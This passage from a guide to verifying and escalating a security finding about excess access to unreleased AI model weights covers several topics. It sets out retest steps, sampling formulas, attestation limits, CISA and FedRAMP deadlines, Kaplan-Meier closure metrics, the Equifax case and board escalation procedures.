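2. List every access route. The query counts only accounts with permission to read. The tester adds accounts that can get in through a group, act as another account, restore a backup or change the permissions. Six administrators turn out to be able to give themselves access without anyone else's approval. The agreed closure criterion doesn't cover that, so the tester records it as a new finding with its own owner.
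3. Test variants. The tester changes one thing at a time, trying a service account, a new member of the research group, someone who has moved to another team, and a backup instead of the main copy. One removed account can still read the decoy because its login session began before the team withdrew the permission. The repair has failed, and the storage team ends all the old sessions. The tester also confirms that approved accounts still work.
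4. Check the cause. The tester creates a folder from the corrected template and sees who can read it. The training system may use its own copy of the template, so the tester also waits for its next checkpoint and inspects that folder. Then every automated script that sets permissions has to run once without restoring any access.
5. Look for the same fault elsewhere. Engineers often make new templates by copying old ones, and another model's folders may have inherited the mistake. The tester searches all the company's storage for any rule that gives the whole research group access by default.
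6. Search past logs. This search finishes last, although the company should have saved the logs at the start. The tester's own logins help to check that the logs are complete, because the tester knows exactly when they happened and can see whether they all appear.

After a step fails and the developer makes a new change, the tester should repeat the earlier steps as well as the failed one, since the change may have undone something. For instance, ending the old sessions might have cut off a program that needs the weights, and an engineer might have restored its access in a hurry.

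Steps 3 to 5 take the most time and are the easiest to skip. The history of software flaws suggests that skipping them is risky. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021), Google's security research team, Project Zero, studied flaws that attackers were using before the software's maker had fixed them. A quarter of those detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws already public. The team blamed incomplete patches, which don't correctly and comprehensively fix the root cause.

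The pattern continued in the first six months of 2022. Stone (2022), a researcher on the same team, judged that more comprehensive patching and regression tests, which automatically check that an old fault has not returned, could have prevented at least half of the cases in that period. Four of the 2022 flaws were variants of ones that attackers had used in 2021. Another flaw was in WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari browser. Its developers fixed it in 2013, a later change undid the fix in 2016, and attackers were using it by 2022. The percentages don't apply to storage permissions, because these are faults in program code and the counts include only attacks that somebody detected. But a repair to storage permissions can fail in the same three ways. It can miss a variant, miss the cause, or be undone later without anyone noticing.

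Stone also told MIT Technology Review (*Google says it's too easy for hackers to find new security flaws*, 2021) that engineers can look for the same vulnerability in other places and for other vulnerabilities in the same blocks of code. The article attributed the shortage of such work largely to time and money. A plan that allows ten days for testing should therefore reserve some of them for steps 3 to 5. An August 2025 update added SI-02(07), an enhancement on root-cause analysis, and a procedure for assessing it, according to NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*.

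### When a sample is enough

A large developer may have thousands of storage folders, and a tester may propose to check some of them. If the tester picks folders at random and finds no faults, a simple formula gives the number needed:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − tolerated rate)

Here n is the number of items to check, rounded up, and ln is the natural logarithm. To see why this works, suppose 5 percent of the folders are faulty. The chance that a randomly chosen folder is sound is 0.95, and the chance that 59 in a row are sound is 0.95 to the 59th power, or just under 5 percent. If all 59 are sound, the tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the folders are faulty. Quality Digest gives this case and a weaker one, in which 22 sound items support 90 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of all items are sound.

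Stricter limits need much larger samples. Process Excellence Network reports that supporting a failure rate below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence takes 299 items without a failure. For a limit of 0.1 percent, the formula gives 2,995. All these figures apply to random sampling from a very large population. In a small population, the same sample supports a somewhat stronger conclusion. If nine of the 180 accounts were faulty, a random sample of 59 would miss all nine only about 2.5 percent of the time.

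A thief needs only one faulty account. If exactly one of the 180 is faulty, a sample of 59 misses it about two times in three. To have a 95 percent chance of catching it, the tester would have to check 171 accounts, and might as well check them all. With 20,000 folders, a clean sample of 299 would satisfy a factory inspector but is close to useless here. It is consistent with nearly 200 faulty folders, and if only one is faulty, the sample has about a 1.5 percent chance of including it.

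A tester should therefore check the full list wherever a script can do it, since a script can read the permissions on 20,000 folders as easily as on 299. The list has to be complete, because neither a full check nor a random sample can find a folder missing from it. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors compare a developer's inventory of models with its training logs, code repositories and deployment systems. The same comparison would show whether a training run saved checkpoints to a folder that the storage team doesn't know about.

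Sampling is still useful where a person has to make each judgment. A script can confirm that an approval exists, but somebody has to read it to decide whether the stated need is real. If the security lead has approved 2,000 requests across all models in a year, reading a random 59 will show whether careless approval is common. The tester must choose the sample, because a storage team that chooses its own examples will naturally choose tidy ones. If the sample includes a bad approval, the tester should have it corrected, find out how it happened and review the rest, rather than cheat by drawing a new sample in the hope of a clean one.

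The formula also shows roughly how long a control has to operate. If the template has produced 59 correct folders in a row, and conditions have stayed much the same, its failure rate is probably below 5 percent. A busy training system might create that many folders in a week. A quarterly review would take almost 15 years to happen 59 times, so a tester can't establish its reliability by counting. The tester has to rely on the review's design, a close look at the few reviews that have happened, and trials, such as leaving one harmless but improper permission in place to see whether the manager notices it.

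### How to test without becoming a new leak

A tester who can see everything is a valuable target. The names of the 41 people with access would help anyone planning to bribe or deceive one of them, and a report on an unfinished repair describes a weakness that still exists. Careful testers therefore take away as little information as they can. They never need the weights, because permissions, logs and decoy files are enough for all six steps.

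The simplest protection is for the tester to view the evidence on the developer's own machine and premises, and leave with only notes and conclusions. This works well for designs and for details of unfixed weaknesses, but nobody else can recheck the evidence later unless the developer preserves it. The tester can ask the developer to seal a copy and can take away its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A second tester can then use the hash to confirm that the sealed copy is the one the first tester saw.

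When the tester needs to analyse data off site, the developer can export the access list with each name replaced by a code. If each person keeps the same code in every export, the tester can count accounts, match them with approvals and notice when a removed account reappears. The developer should generate the codes at random or with a secret key, because an outsider could reverse a plain hash of an email address by trying likely addresses. The tester should be able to pick a few codes and see the real names on site. Otherwise, the developer could hide an awkward account by leaving it out or giving it someone else's code.

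In a supervised query, the tester writes the query, an employee runs it on the live system while the tester watches, and the developer checks the output for secrets before it leaves the room. The tester needs to confirm that the query is running on the live system, since a test copy might have fewer excess permissions. One way to check is to have the employee give a new dummy account access to the decoy and rerun the query. If the dummy account doesn't appear in the results, the query is reading the wrong system or missing a route by which accounts get access.

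In a signed log, the logging system adds a cryptographic signature to each batch of entries and includes the hash of the previous batch, so anyone who later edits or deletes an entry breaks the chain of hashes. The signatures don't show that the system recorded every read, or that nobody misused the signing key. The tester can partly check for missing entries by comparing the log with their own logins. To guard against misuse of the key, the developer can give the latest hash to an outsider every day. A forger would then have to make the false log match the hashes the outsider already holds.

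All of these arrangements restrict the tester somewhat, and a strict enough restriction on handling also limits the scope of the test. Having to examine the backups on site is an inconvenience, but a tester who can't examine them at all has no result for them and, under PCAOB's rule, could not give an opinion.

Testers' access should be controlled as strictly as everyone else's. Each tester should have a named account that can read the decoy but not the weights, and that expires on a fixed date. After that date, someone should confirm that the account no longer works, so that the retest doesn't leave an unneeded account open.

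### What attestation can prove

Attestation could let an outsider check some settings without seeing the system. As a machine starts, it records a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it loads. A security chip signs both the fingerprint and a random number that the outsider has just supplied, using a key that should never leave the chip. The random number prevents the company from reusing an old signature. The outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one expected for approved software.

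By itself, attestation proves only which software the machine has loaded. If the fingerprint also includes the access rules, an outsider could confirm that a particular machine is running approved software with a rule allowing only 30 named accounts to read the weights. The proof is more useful when the key management system releases the decryption key only to a machine with the right fingerprint. If someone then changed the rule on that machine, it would no longer get the key, so attestation would help to enforce the rule as well as report it.

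In the invented finding, such a proof could stay valid while more people gained access to the weights. Suppose the rule reads "members of the research group may read the weights", and a separate directory stores the group's membership. The group could grow from 30 people to 180 without any change to the rule or the fingerprint, and the outsider would still receive a valid proof every day. To prevent this, the fingerprint would also have to cover the membership list, and someone would have to approve a new expected value whenever a person joined or left.

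Attestation also proves nothing about machines that aren't asked to attest, such as a forgotten research server that holds a copy of the weights. It can't show that the approved software is free of flaws, or that each of the 30 people needs access. And it depends on the chip's signing key staying secret, because anyone who extracted the key could produce convincing answers from their own machine.

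Recent guidance for model developers makes more use of signing, a simpler technique. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's June 2026 guidelines, auditors verify that developers sign their weights and checkpoints and validate them before deployment. Signing protects against tampering, because a changed file no longer matches its signature, but it does not protect against theft, because a stolen copy carries the same valid signature as the original. Auditors should therefore not count "cryptographically signed weights" in a developer's evidence towards closing a finding about who can read the weights.

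Attestation should be most informative on systems whose software rarely changes. RAND's August 2026 design for highly secure data centres has fixed software and little connectivity, so an expected fingerprint could stay valid for a long time and a mismatch would deserve an immediate explanation. Attestation is much harder on a research cluster, because engineers constantly change the software and somebody has to review a new expected fingerprint for each change. If the reviewers approve new fingerprints without checking them, the outsider will receive valid proofs of whatever the engineers installed.

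## Setting deadlines and checking again later

The storage team in the invented case has 30 days to close the 180-account finding. That deadline means little until the company decides when the 30 days start, who may extend them, and who checks again after the finding is closed.

### When the clock starts

A deadline can run from the day someone found the weakness, the day a repair became available, or the day an authority ordered the repair. The choice of starting day can matter more than the number of days allowed. In October 2026, the maintainers of the web programming language PHP released a patch for two critical flaws on the 21st. CISA added the flaws to its catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) on the 26th and gave federal agencies until the 29th, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*. The deadline was three days after CISA listed the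 flaws and eight days after the patch came out.

Attackers started before the listing. In ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reports thousands of attempted attacks before the public announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours of it. But the security company CrowdStrike had seen no successful attack by 23 October, according to MeriTalk.

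The only sensible time to start the deadline for removing a surplus permission is when it is discovered, because there is no patch to wait for and no public catalogue to consult. CMS uses the same rule. If the severity meeting takes place three weeks after the review, the storage team has nine of its 30 days left. This is tight, but it gives the company a reason to hold the meeting sooner. The deadline should count calendar days, as deadlines for US agencies do, because an intruder can copy weights at the weekend.

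### CISA's deadlines since June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing CISA to issue new binding operational directives, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). These directives are compulsory for federal civilian agencies. Eight days later, CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04, which replaced directives from 2019 and 2021. The 2021 directive gave agencies 14 days to fix recent flaws in the KEV catalogue and six months to fix older ones, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026).

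Under the new directive, an agency answers four questions about each flaw. Can people outside reach the affected system? Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue? Can an attacker automate every step of using it? Would the attacker gain total or only partial control of the system? *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* (Netzer, 2026) reproduces the deadlines for all 16 combinations of answers, which reduce to a short table.

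| Criteria the flaw meets | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Three or four | 3 days |
| Two | 14 days, or 60 if the two are automation and total control |
| Only KEV listing | 14 days |
| Only public exposure, or only automation | 60 days |
| Only total control, or none | The system's next major upgrade |

Some three-day cases also require "forensic triage", a quick investigation of whether an intruder has already got in. It applies when a flaw in the KEV catalogue gives total control and meets at least one of the other two criteria. CISA requires it because a patch "generally does not evict a threat actor", as quoted in ABA Banking Journal's *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities* (2026). CISA's guidance tells agencies to collect the evidence before they patch and produce a report within 48 to 72 hours of the listing, according to Inside Privacy's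 *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. In the invented case, the storage logs should likewise be collected before the weakness is fixed.

Agencies must follow the timetable from 7 December 2026. After that, CISA will reconsider the time limits every fiscal year, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (2026).

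Whether agencies can meet a three-day limit is disputed. Chris Butera of CISA told Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026) that at one agency, only 1 percent of vulnerabilities would fall under it, while more than 60 percent could wait for the next system update. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can keep up that pace today. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and worries that companies will mistake them for a schedule everyone should follow. Butera's figures come from a single unnamed agency, so they don't show whether agencies in general can meet the limit, but they do show how CISA expects them to work that fast, which is by postponing most of their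 other repairs.

An AI developer that copied the table would protect its weights badly. CISA designed the directive for flaws numbered in the public list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and one company's permission template will never have a CVE number. Suppose the reviewer answers the four questions anyway. Outsiders can't reach the storage, and the weakness isn't in the catalogue. An attacker could easily automate the copying but would gain only partial control, because the accounts can read files but not change them. The table allows 60 days for that combination, twice as long as the company has allowed itself to fix a weakness through which it could lose the whole model.

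### FedRAMP and the payment-card rules

FedRAMP had planned to make its new vulnerability rules compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. After CISA's directive, FedRAMP (2026) announced in a June notice, shortly before the rules were final, that they would become compulsory on 7 December 2026. A shorter grace period would end on 7 March 2027 and be open only to providers under a corrective action plan that every agency is told about. FedRAMP also judged that monthly scans, which most of its older certified services rely on, are insufficient.

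One new rule, useful well beyond cloud services, requires providers to assume that an attacker can automate an exploit unless they have evidence that the attacker can't. Agencies may need a similar default. In its directive *BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA commits to publishing three of the four answers for every CVE number, but Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, counts such ratings for only 45.8 percent. Garrity's employer sells the missing ratings, so it has a financial interest in the gap. Still, a reviewer who doesn't know how hard a weakness is to exploit should choose the shorter deadline and lengthen it if the evidence allows.

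Businesses that handle card payments follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the major card companies created. Version 4.0.1, from 2024, requires them to install critical security patches within one month of release. They must also scan their internal systems at least every three months and rescan until the scan confirms that they have resolved the high-risk and critical weaknesses. An approved outside company scans their internet-facing systems on the same schedule and rescans as needed. Both kinds of scan must be repeated after a significant change to the systems. When a penetration test finds an exploitable weakness, the testers must repeat the test after the repair.

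PCI DSS therefore requires the retest as well as the fix, so a merchant who installs the patch but skips the rescan has not complied. But scanners mostly detect known software flaws. A scanner would not flag 150 researchers having permission to read a folder, because the storage system is working as configured. For access to weights, the equivalent of a rescan is rerunning the reviewer's saved query and repeating the attempts to log in and read the decoy.

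### What may stop the clock, and who may extend it

Under BOD 26-04, the deadline for fixing a flaw changes when the facts about its risk change. Inside Privacy gives the example of taking a system off the internet. Comparing the rows of the full table shows that this lengthens the deadline for six of the eight combinations that involve an exposed system. For an automatable flaw that gives total control and has no known exploitation, the deadline goes from three days to 60. If attackers are already using the same flaw, it stays at three days. FedRAMP is more lenient because a provider need not fully repair a flaw once it has reduced the risk enough that an attacker can no longer automate the flaw's exploitation or reach it from the internet.

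Neither approach suits the 180 accounts. The daily limit of 1 gigabyte lowers the risk somewhat, but if the storage team could use it to justify delaying the template, 150 people would still have access they don't need and the team would have no reason to hurry. For weights, it is safer to keep the deadline in force until the weakness is closed. A supplier's delay, a holiday or a freeze on changes before a product launch may be a good reason for more time, but the owner should have to ask for it.

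CISA's guidance similarly doesn't let an agency grant its own exception. The default is to install the available patch, and an agency that would have "severe difficulty" doing so must contact CISA. Wiley Rein's lawyers point out that the guidance doesn't address flaws for which no patch exists. Most honest requests for more time would involve such flaws.

A developer can adopt a similar rule. The owner requests an extension before the due date and identifies the specific obstacle, the work already done, the proposed new date and the latest test of the temporary safeguard. Someone who doesn't manage the repair, such as the chief information security officer, decides whether to grant the extension. As in the CMS plan, the original date stays in the record.

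An extension should also cover only the work that is blocked. Suppose 12 of the surplus accounts belong to a training run that will finish on day 38 and would crash without them. The company can extend the deadline for those 12 to day 40 and leave the other 138 due on day 30. If the owner asks again on day 40, a more senior executive should decide, because repeated extensions amount to accepting the risk without anyone signing off on it. If a deadline passes without an extension, the matter should go to the board.

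### The safeguard needs its own test and end date

Like any control, the daily limit can fail. A tester can check it on day 3 by placing a worthless file of slightly more than 1 gigabyte in the storage and trying to read all of it. The system should stop the download, and the alert should reach a person who acts on it. The tester can then try ways around the limit. If the system counts each login session separately, an attacker can get past the limit by logging in again. If the count resets at midnight, an attacker can take 2 gigabytes within a few minutes around midnight. The limit might also cover the main storage but not the backups.

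The limit on each account protects the model less as time passes, even if it works perfectly. Within 30 days, an attacker needs at least four accounts to take 100 gigabytes, which may be enough of the model to be useful. With a 60-day deadline, two accounts are enough. By day 100, one dishonest employee could take that much without exceeding the limit.

An extension should therefore come with a tighter limit. In the worst case, the attacker has already taken 30 gigabytes through each account by day 30. For the attacker to still need four accounts on day 60, each account can be allowed only about 3 gigabytes more over the second month, or roughly 100 megabytes a day. Most people will dislike working under that limit, which may encourage them to finish the repair.

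The safeguard should end on the finding's due date, and the company has to decide in advance what the system does on that date. If only the safeguard expires, a forgotten finding leaves 150 people with unrestricted access. It is better for the surplus permissions to expire at the same time. Then, if the finding is forgotten, the weights stay protected and the storage team will hear complaints from researchers.

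### What faster attacks do to a 30-day limit

CISA expects attackers' use of AI to shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on unpatched systems. In *How CISA's BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization*, DePinto and Wang go further, saying that flaws that once took skilled hackers weeks or months to exploit can now take hours or minutes. They give no data for this claim, and they work for Datadog, which sells security software. The rush of attempted attacks on PHP fits the claim, but Cloudflare's figures don't show how much of that traffic involved AI.

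A simple model shows what a faster attacker does to a fixed deadline. Suppose an attacker is equally likely to find and use an open weakness on any day, and takes m days on average. The chance of an attack within t days is then:

1 − e^(−t/m)

If m is 60 days, a weakness that stays open for 30 days has a 39 percent chance of being exploited. If AI tools cut m to 10 days, the chance rises to 95 percent. To get back to 39 percent, the company would have to close the weakness in five days. In this model, the deadline must shrink in the same proportion as the attacker's time. These values of m are invented, and nobody has good estimates of m for weaknesses in access to weights.

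The argument is strongest for flaws in widely used software, because a published patch shows every attacker where to look. The fault in the company's template is private, so an outsider first has to get into the network and discover it. An insider, or a program running with an insider's permissions, may need no time at all, because a tool that lists every file an account can read would find the weights on its first run.

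The storage team need not do everything in three days. It has to correct the template, contact the people who use 150 accounts and avoid breaking a training run, and a hurried repair is more likely to need redoing. But the company can set separate deadlines for making the weights safer and for closing the finding. With m at 10 days, an effective safeguard on day 3 leaves a 26 percent chance of an attack before it takes effect, compared with a 95 percent chance of an attack at some point in the 30 days. A 30-day limit for the full repair is defensible only if something else protects the weights much sooner. If the company can't devise a safeguard that passes its test, it should suspend the surplus access at once and deal with the resulting complaints.

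### A schedule for the 180 accounts

All the dates below count from the day the reviewer found the weakness.

| When | What happens | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | The storage team applies the daily limit, and a tester tries to exceed it | The download continues, or nobody responds to the alert |
| Day 30 | The tester completes the retest against the closure criterion, and the safeguard ends | Any of the five agreed results is missing |
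| Day 90 | A tester reruns the query, creates a folder from the template and tries a removed account | Any account can read the weights without a current approval |
| Day 180 | The same checks, plus a reading of the approvals granted since day 30 | As on day 90, or approvals that state no real need |
| After any major system change | The day-90 checks, before the new system holds any weights if possible | As on day 90 |

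The later checks are much smaller than the retest. A tester with the saved query, the decoy file and the list of approvals can probably finish one in a day. The day-180 check includes the approvals because by then the security lead is likely to have started approving every request, even if the template still works.

"Major change" needs a definition, or each team can decide that its own change was minor. For this finding, the definition could cover a new storage system, a new training cluster, a merger of staff directories, a new cloud partner and any edit to the permission template. The team making the change should be required to notify whoever schedules the checks. A later change undid the WebKit repair after three years, so the duty to check after major changes should not expire.

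The tester should also make at least one check without warning. An engineer who knows that the next check is on day 90 can restore a convenient permission on day 31 and remove it on day 89.

### How long a returning fault goes unseen

If checks come every T days and a fault is equally likely to arise at any moment between two checks, it goes undetected for T/2 days on average. The delay ranges from almost nothing, for a fault that appears just before a check, to nearly T days, for one that appears just after. The average is 45 days with checks every 90 days, and 12 hours with a script that runs every night.

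The schedule has intervals of 60 days and then 90 days between checks. A fault that arises between day 30 and day 180 has a 40 percent chance of falling in the shorter interval, where the next check is 30 days away on average, and a 60 percent chance of falling in the longer one, where the next check is 45 days away on average. The overall average is 39 days.

These figures assume that every check finds the fault. If each check has a one-in-three chance of missing it, a fault under the 90-day cycle lasts 90 days on average, twice the earlier figure. It may be worth improving each check before increasing the number of checks.

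Faults in permissions also tend to come with changes, which is the reason for the last row of the schedule. If a move to a new storage system on day 100 restores the old template, the next dated check is 80 days away, but a check the day after the move would find the fault.

Even a nightly script would usually report the fault too late to prevent a theft, because a thief with a fast connection needs only minutes. But frequent checks reduce the number of days on which a theft is possible. If two such faults arise each year, checks every 90 days leave the weights exposed for about 90 days of the year, and nightly checks for about one. The company should therefore run the saved query every night and keep the dated checks for problems the query can't detect, such as old login sessions or administrators who can grant themselves access.

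### Why averages over closed findings flatter

A director will eventually ask how quickly the company fixes its security weaknesses. Suppose it has recorded ten. It fixed six of them, after 10, 20, 20, 30, 45 and 60 days. The other four are still open more than 90 days after discovery.

The median time to close the six closed findings is 25 days, which is within a 30-day limit, but it leaves out the four slowest repairs because they haven't finished. Measuring only closed findings also gives the team a reason to leave the hard ones open. If the team closes one of the old findings on day 120, the mean for closed findings rises from about 31 days to about 44, so the team looks slower for having finished the repair.

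Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They usually use the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which counts every patient for as long as the researchers observed them. For security findings, each time one or more close, the estimated share still open is multiplied by (1 − closed/open), where "closed" is the number that just closed and "open" is the number open just before.

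| Day | Open just before | Closed that day | Share still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 20 | 9 | 2 | 70% |
| 30 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
| 45 | 6 | 1 | 50% |
| 60 | 5 | 1 | 40% |

The median is 45 days, not 25, because day 45 is the first day on which the share still open falls to half. That is well past the limit. Some software reports 52.5 days instead, the midpoint between days 45 and 60, because the share is exactly half throughout that interval.

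A director could get the same answer for these ten findings by counting, but the method becomes necessary when some findings are new. If two of the four open findings were only 25 days old, the company would know that they had stayed open for 25 days, but not whether they would still be open after day 45. The calculation counts them as open until day 25 and leaves them out after that. The share of findings still open after day 45 would then be 42 percent, and the median would still be 45 days.

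A risk acceptance must not count as a closure. If an executive accepted the risk on all four open findings on day 15 and the company recorded them as closed, the median for all ten would fall to 17.5 days even though none of the four had been fixed.

Beside the median, the company should report the overdue share, which is the proportion of all findings that are open past their original due date. Here it is four in ten. Two others closed late, so six in ten missed the 30-day limit, and the company should report that too. A third figure to report is the recurrence rate, which is the proportion of rechecked closed findings that were open again. If testers have rechecked three of the six closed findings and one had come back, the rate is one in three. Dividing by all six would halve the rate by assuming that the three unchecked findings stayed closed. A finding that comes back should keep its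 original discovery date, or each recurrence will look like a new and promptly handled problem.

With ten findings, all these figures are rough. One more closure can move the median by weeks, so directors should look at the list of overdue findings before any trend.

### How long repairs take in practice

Most public figures on repair times are for software flaws. According to Tenable, CISA justified its directive partly with numbers from Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report. In 2025, organisations fully repaired 26 percent of the flaws in the KEV catalogue, down from 38 percent the year before, and the median time to a full repair rose to 43 days.

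These two numbers are hard to reconcile. If organisations fully repaired only about a quarter of the flaws, a median repair time for all of them can't be calculated yet, because fewer than half had closed. The 43 days therefore probably cover only finished repairs, which makes repair look faster than it was. Verizon's 2024 edition used survival analysis, the family of methods that includes Kaplan-Meier, and estimated that organisations needed about 55 days after a patch became available to repair half of their KEV flaws. The populations differ between editions, so the two figures don't show a trend. Both are longer than 30 days, even though attackers were known to be using these flaws and most of the flaws had a patch available.

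No comparable public figures exist for how quickly developers fix weaknesses in access to model weights. A developer might be faster because it controls its own permissions and needn't wait for a supplier, or slower because nobody publishes a list of its overdue repairs.

GAO does publish such a list about federal agencies. Its staff check progress on each recommendation at least once a year and post the status on its website as open, partially addressed, closed as implemented, or closed as not implemented. The last category prevents an agency from counting an abandoned recommendation as a success. GAO's main measure is the share of recommendations that agencies implement within four years, which in recent years has been about 70 to 80 percent. Every recommendation from the starting year counts, so an agency can't improve the result by leaving the hard ones open.

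The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) checks on its recommendations every year and keeps a public record of them, yet between a fifth and a third are still not in place after four years. Many of these recommendations require new policies or money from Congress, and four years is far too long to leave a weakness in access to weights unfixed. Still, a developer that makes no later checks has little reason to expect a better result.

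### Equifax's audit of 2015

Equifax, an American company that keeps credit records on most adults in the country, had a written policy that gave staff 48 hours to patch a critical flaw. In 2015, its internal auditors checked whether staff were following the policy. A US Senate subcommittee described the results in *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach* (2019).

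The auditors found more than 8,500 vulnerabilities with overdue patches at Equifax. Over 1,000 of them were critical, high or medium risk and were on systems that people outside the company could reach. Equifax had no complete inventory of its systems, so it couldn't know where patches were needed. It also relied on what the auditors called an "honor system", with no reliable check that staff had installed patches.

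Equifax did not audit its patching again before the breach, and several of the problems from 2015 remained in 2017. In March of that year, the government warned of a critical flaw in Apache Struts, a free software package for building websites. Equifax sent the warning to a list of about 400 people, but the developer who knew that the company used Struts was not on it. The developer's manager was on the list but did not pass the warning on. Equifax then scanned its network for the flaw but missed the vulnerable system, a website where customers disputed errors in their credit records. Attackers entered through that site in May and stayed until the end of July, taking personal data on more than 145 million people.

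Checks 90 and 180 days after Equifax's 2015 audit would have shown, well before the Struts warning, whether the company had built the inventory its staff would need to find the vulnerable site. A follow-up audit still might not have prevented the breach, since it could have produced another list that nobody acted on.

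## Taking unresolved findings to the board

Equifax's auditors accurately described the company's patching problems in 2015, but no system required anyone senior to respond by a deadline. An escalation procedure should prevent this by specifying which events send a finding to someone more senior and how long that person has to make and record a decision.

In the invented case, the developer closes the finding on time for all but 12 of the 180 accounts. Those 12 have an extension to day 40, because a training run uses them to read settings files stored in the same folder as the weights. The run crashes and restarts, and will now finish on day 70. A second request for more time goes to the chief operating officer, who is also responsible for the training schedule. On day 38, the chief operating officer accepts the risk until the run ends. The head of internal audit objects, because the board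 has ruled that no executive may leave a high-severity weakness in access to unreleased weights open for more than 45 days.

### Triggers, steps and time limits

| Trigger | What sets it off | Who hears first |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue | The due date passes without an extension | Board committee |
| Reopened | A later check finds that the weakness has come back | Chief information security officer |
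| Severity raised | New facts raise the rating to high or critical | Chief information security officer |
| Evidence refused | A tester asks for evidence within the agreed scope and doesn't get it within three days | Chief executive |
| Risk acceptance disputed | The reviewer or the head of internal audit believes that an executive has accepted more risk than the board allows | Chief executive |

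The time limits below suit findings rated high or critical. Lower-rated findings can go into a quarterly list, because directors who get reports on every minor delay will soon stop reading them.

| Step | Who decides | Time allowed | Decision to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chief information security officer | 3 days | A new plan with dates and a tested safeguard, or a refusal with reasons |
| 2 | Chief executive | 3 days | An order to finish the repair, more staff or money, or a risk acceptance within the board's limits |
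| 3 | The board committee that oversees security | 7 days | An order to management or a risk acceptance, with conditions and an end date |
| 4 | The full board | 7 days | The same, if the committee lacks the authority or management hasn't carried out its order |

If nobody decides in the time allowed, the finding moves up automatically, so a finding that starts at step 1 gets a decision within 20 days. Many boards meet only about four times a year, and a finding held for the next meeting would wait about 45 days on average. The committee therefore needs a way to meet at short notice. If the evidence suggests that someone has copied the weights, the chair should hear about it the same day.

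In the invented case, the dispute reaches the chief executive on day 39. The chief executive sides with the chief operating officer on day 42, and the head of internal audit tells the committee's chair that afternoon. The committee meets on day 45.

### What the internal-audit standards require

The head of internal audit has professional rules to rely on. The Global Internal Audit Standards require auditors to communicate truthfully and take appropriate action even in difficult situations (Institute of Internal Auditors, 2024). The institute, the profession's international association, issued the standards in January 2024, and they took effect a year later (Grant Thornton, 2024).

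Under Standard 15.2, auditors "must confirm that management has implemented" their recommendations or its own action plans, according to *A brief guide to follow up* by ACCA, a professional body for accountants. They must also ask about progress, reassess significant findings more thoroughly and track the status of each action. The guide adds that senior managers and the audit committee need to know whether the work was done correctly and within the timescales management originally offered.

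If management misses a deadline, the auditors must obtain an explanation, record it and discuss it with the head of internal audit. That person must then decide whether senior managers have accepted too much risk through delay or inaction. This matters because a manager can leave a weakness open for months without signing a risk acceptance.

If the head of internal audit concludes that management has accepted more risk than the organisation tolerates, Standard 11.5 requires the two to discuss it. If senior management doesn't resolve the matter, the head of internal audit must take it to the board, but is not responsible for resolving the risk.

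The procedure depends on the board setting in advance how much risk it tolerates. Without the 45-day rule in the invented case, the head of internal audit and the chief operating officer would have no agreed standard for settling their disagreement about the 12 accounts. Many boards express their tolerance in phrases such as "low appetite for security risk", which are too vague for anyone to show that the limit has been exceeded. A limit for weaknesses in the protection of model weights should state the kind of weakness, its severity and the number of days it may remain unresolved.

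### Why the reporting line must bypass the systems' owner

The chief operating officer in the example is responsible for the schedule that the repair would delay. If the head of internal audit reported only to that officer, the directors would learn about the dispute from someone involved in it, or not at all. The chief information security officer has a milder conflict of interest, since a long list of open findings reflects badly on whoever runs security.

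*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) recommends that auditors report directly to the board or its audit committee. It also recommends that they be independent of the product and safety teams and have no incentives tied to developing or deploying models. AI companies may find it hard to keep auditors independent because few people understand both auditing and the companies' systems. A company that recruits auditors from its own security team can ask them to observe a cooling-off period before auditing controls they helped design.

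Gomez and colleagues think a mixed arrangement strikes the best balance, with a permanent head of internal audit bringing in outside specialists. The most sensitive material can then stay with the internal auditors, or with their head alone. That suits model weights, but it may prevent the specialists from seeing logs or configurations. In that case, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to say that they offer only limited assurance and explain why. The board paper should repeat that warning.

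The paper's advice on timing is more useful after a repair than during a dispute. It suggests repeating an audit every three or six months after a major control failure, to confirm that the fix still works. Its quickest option for an unplanned audit takes six to eight weeks, which is longer than the 30-day deadline for the 180 accounts, so the committee should decide the dispute on the evidence the tester already has.

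In December 2025, the paper found little evidence that independent checks at frontier developers went beyond specific technical claims to cover the company's controls as a whole. Its proposals draw on banking and other industries, and it does not report any trial of them at an AI company.

### What the board paper should contain

A director doesn't need security training to choose between a five-day delay and a known exposure. The paper should begin with the decision that management or the auditor wants, and the date by which directors must make it. It then needs to answer these questions in ordinary language:

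- What is wrong? Twelve accounts can read the weights of an unreleased model without the approval that company policy requires.
- Who could exploit it? Anyone who controls one of those accounts, including a dishonest employee.
- Has anyone done so? The logs show no unexplained reads in the last 90 days. For earlier periods, the company doesn't know.
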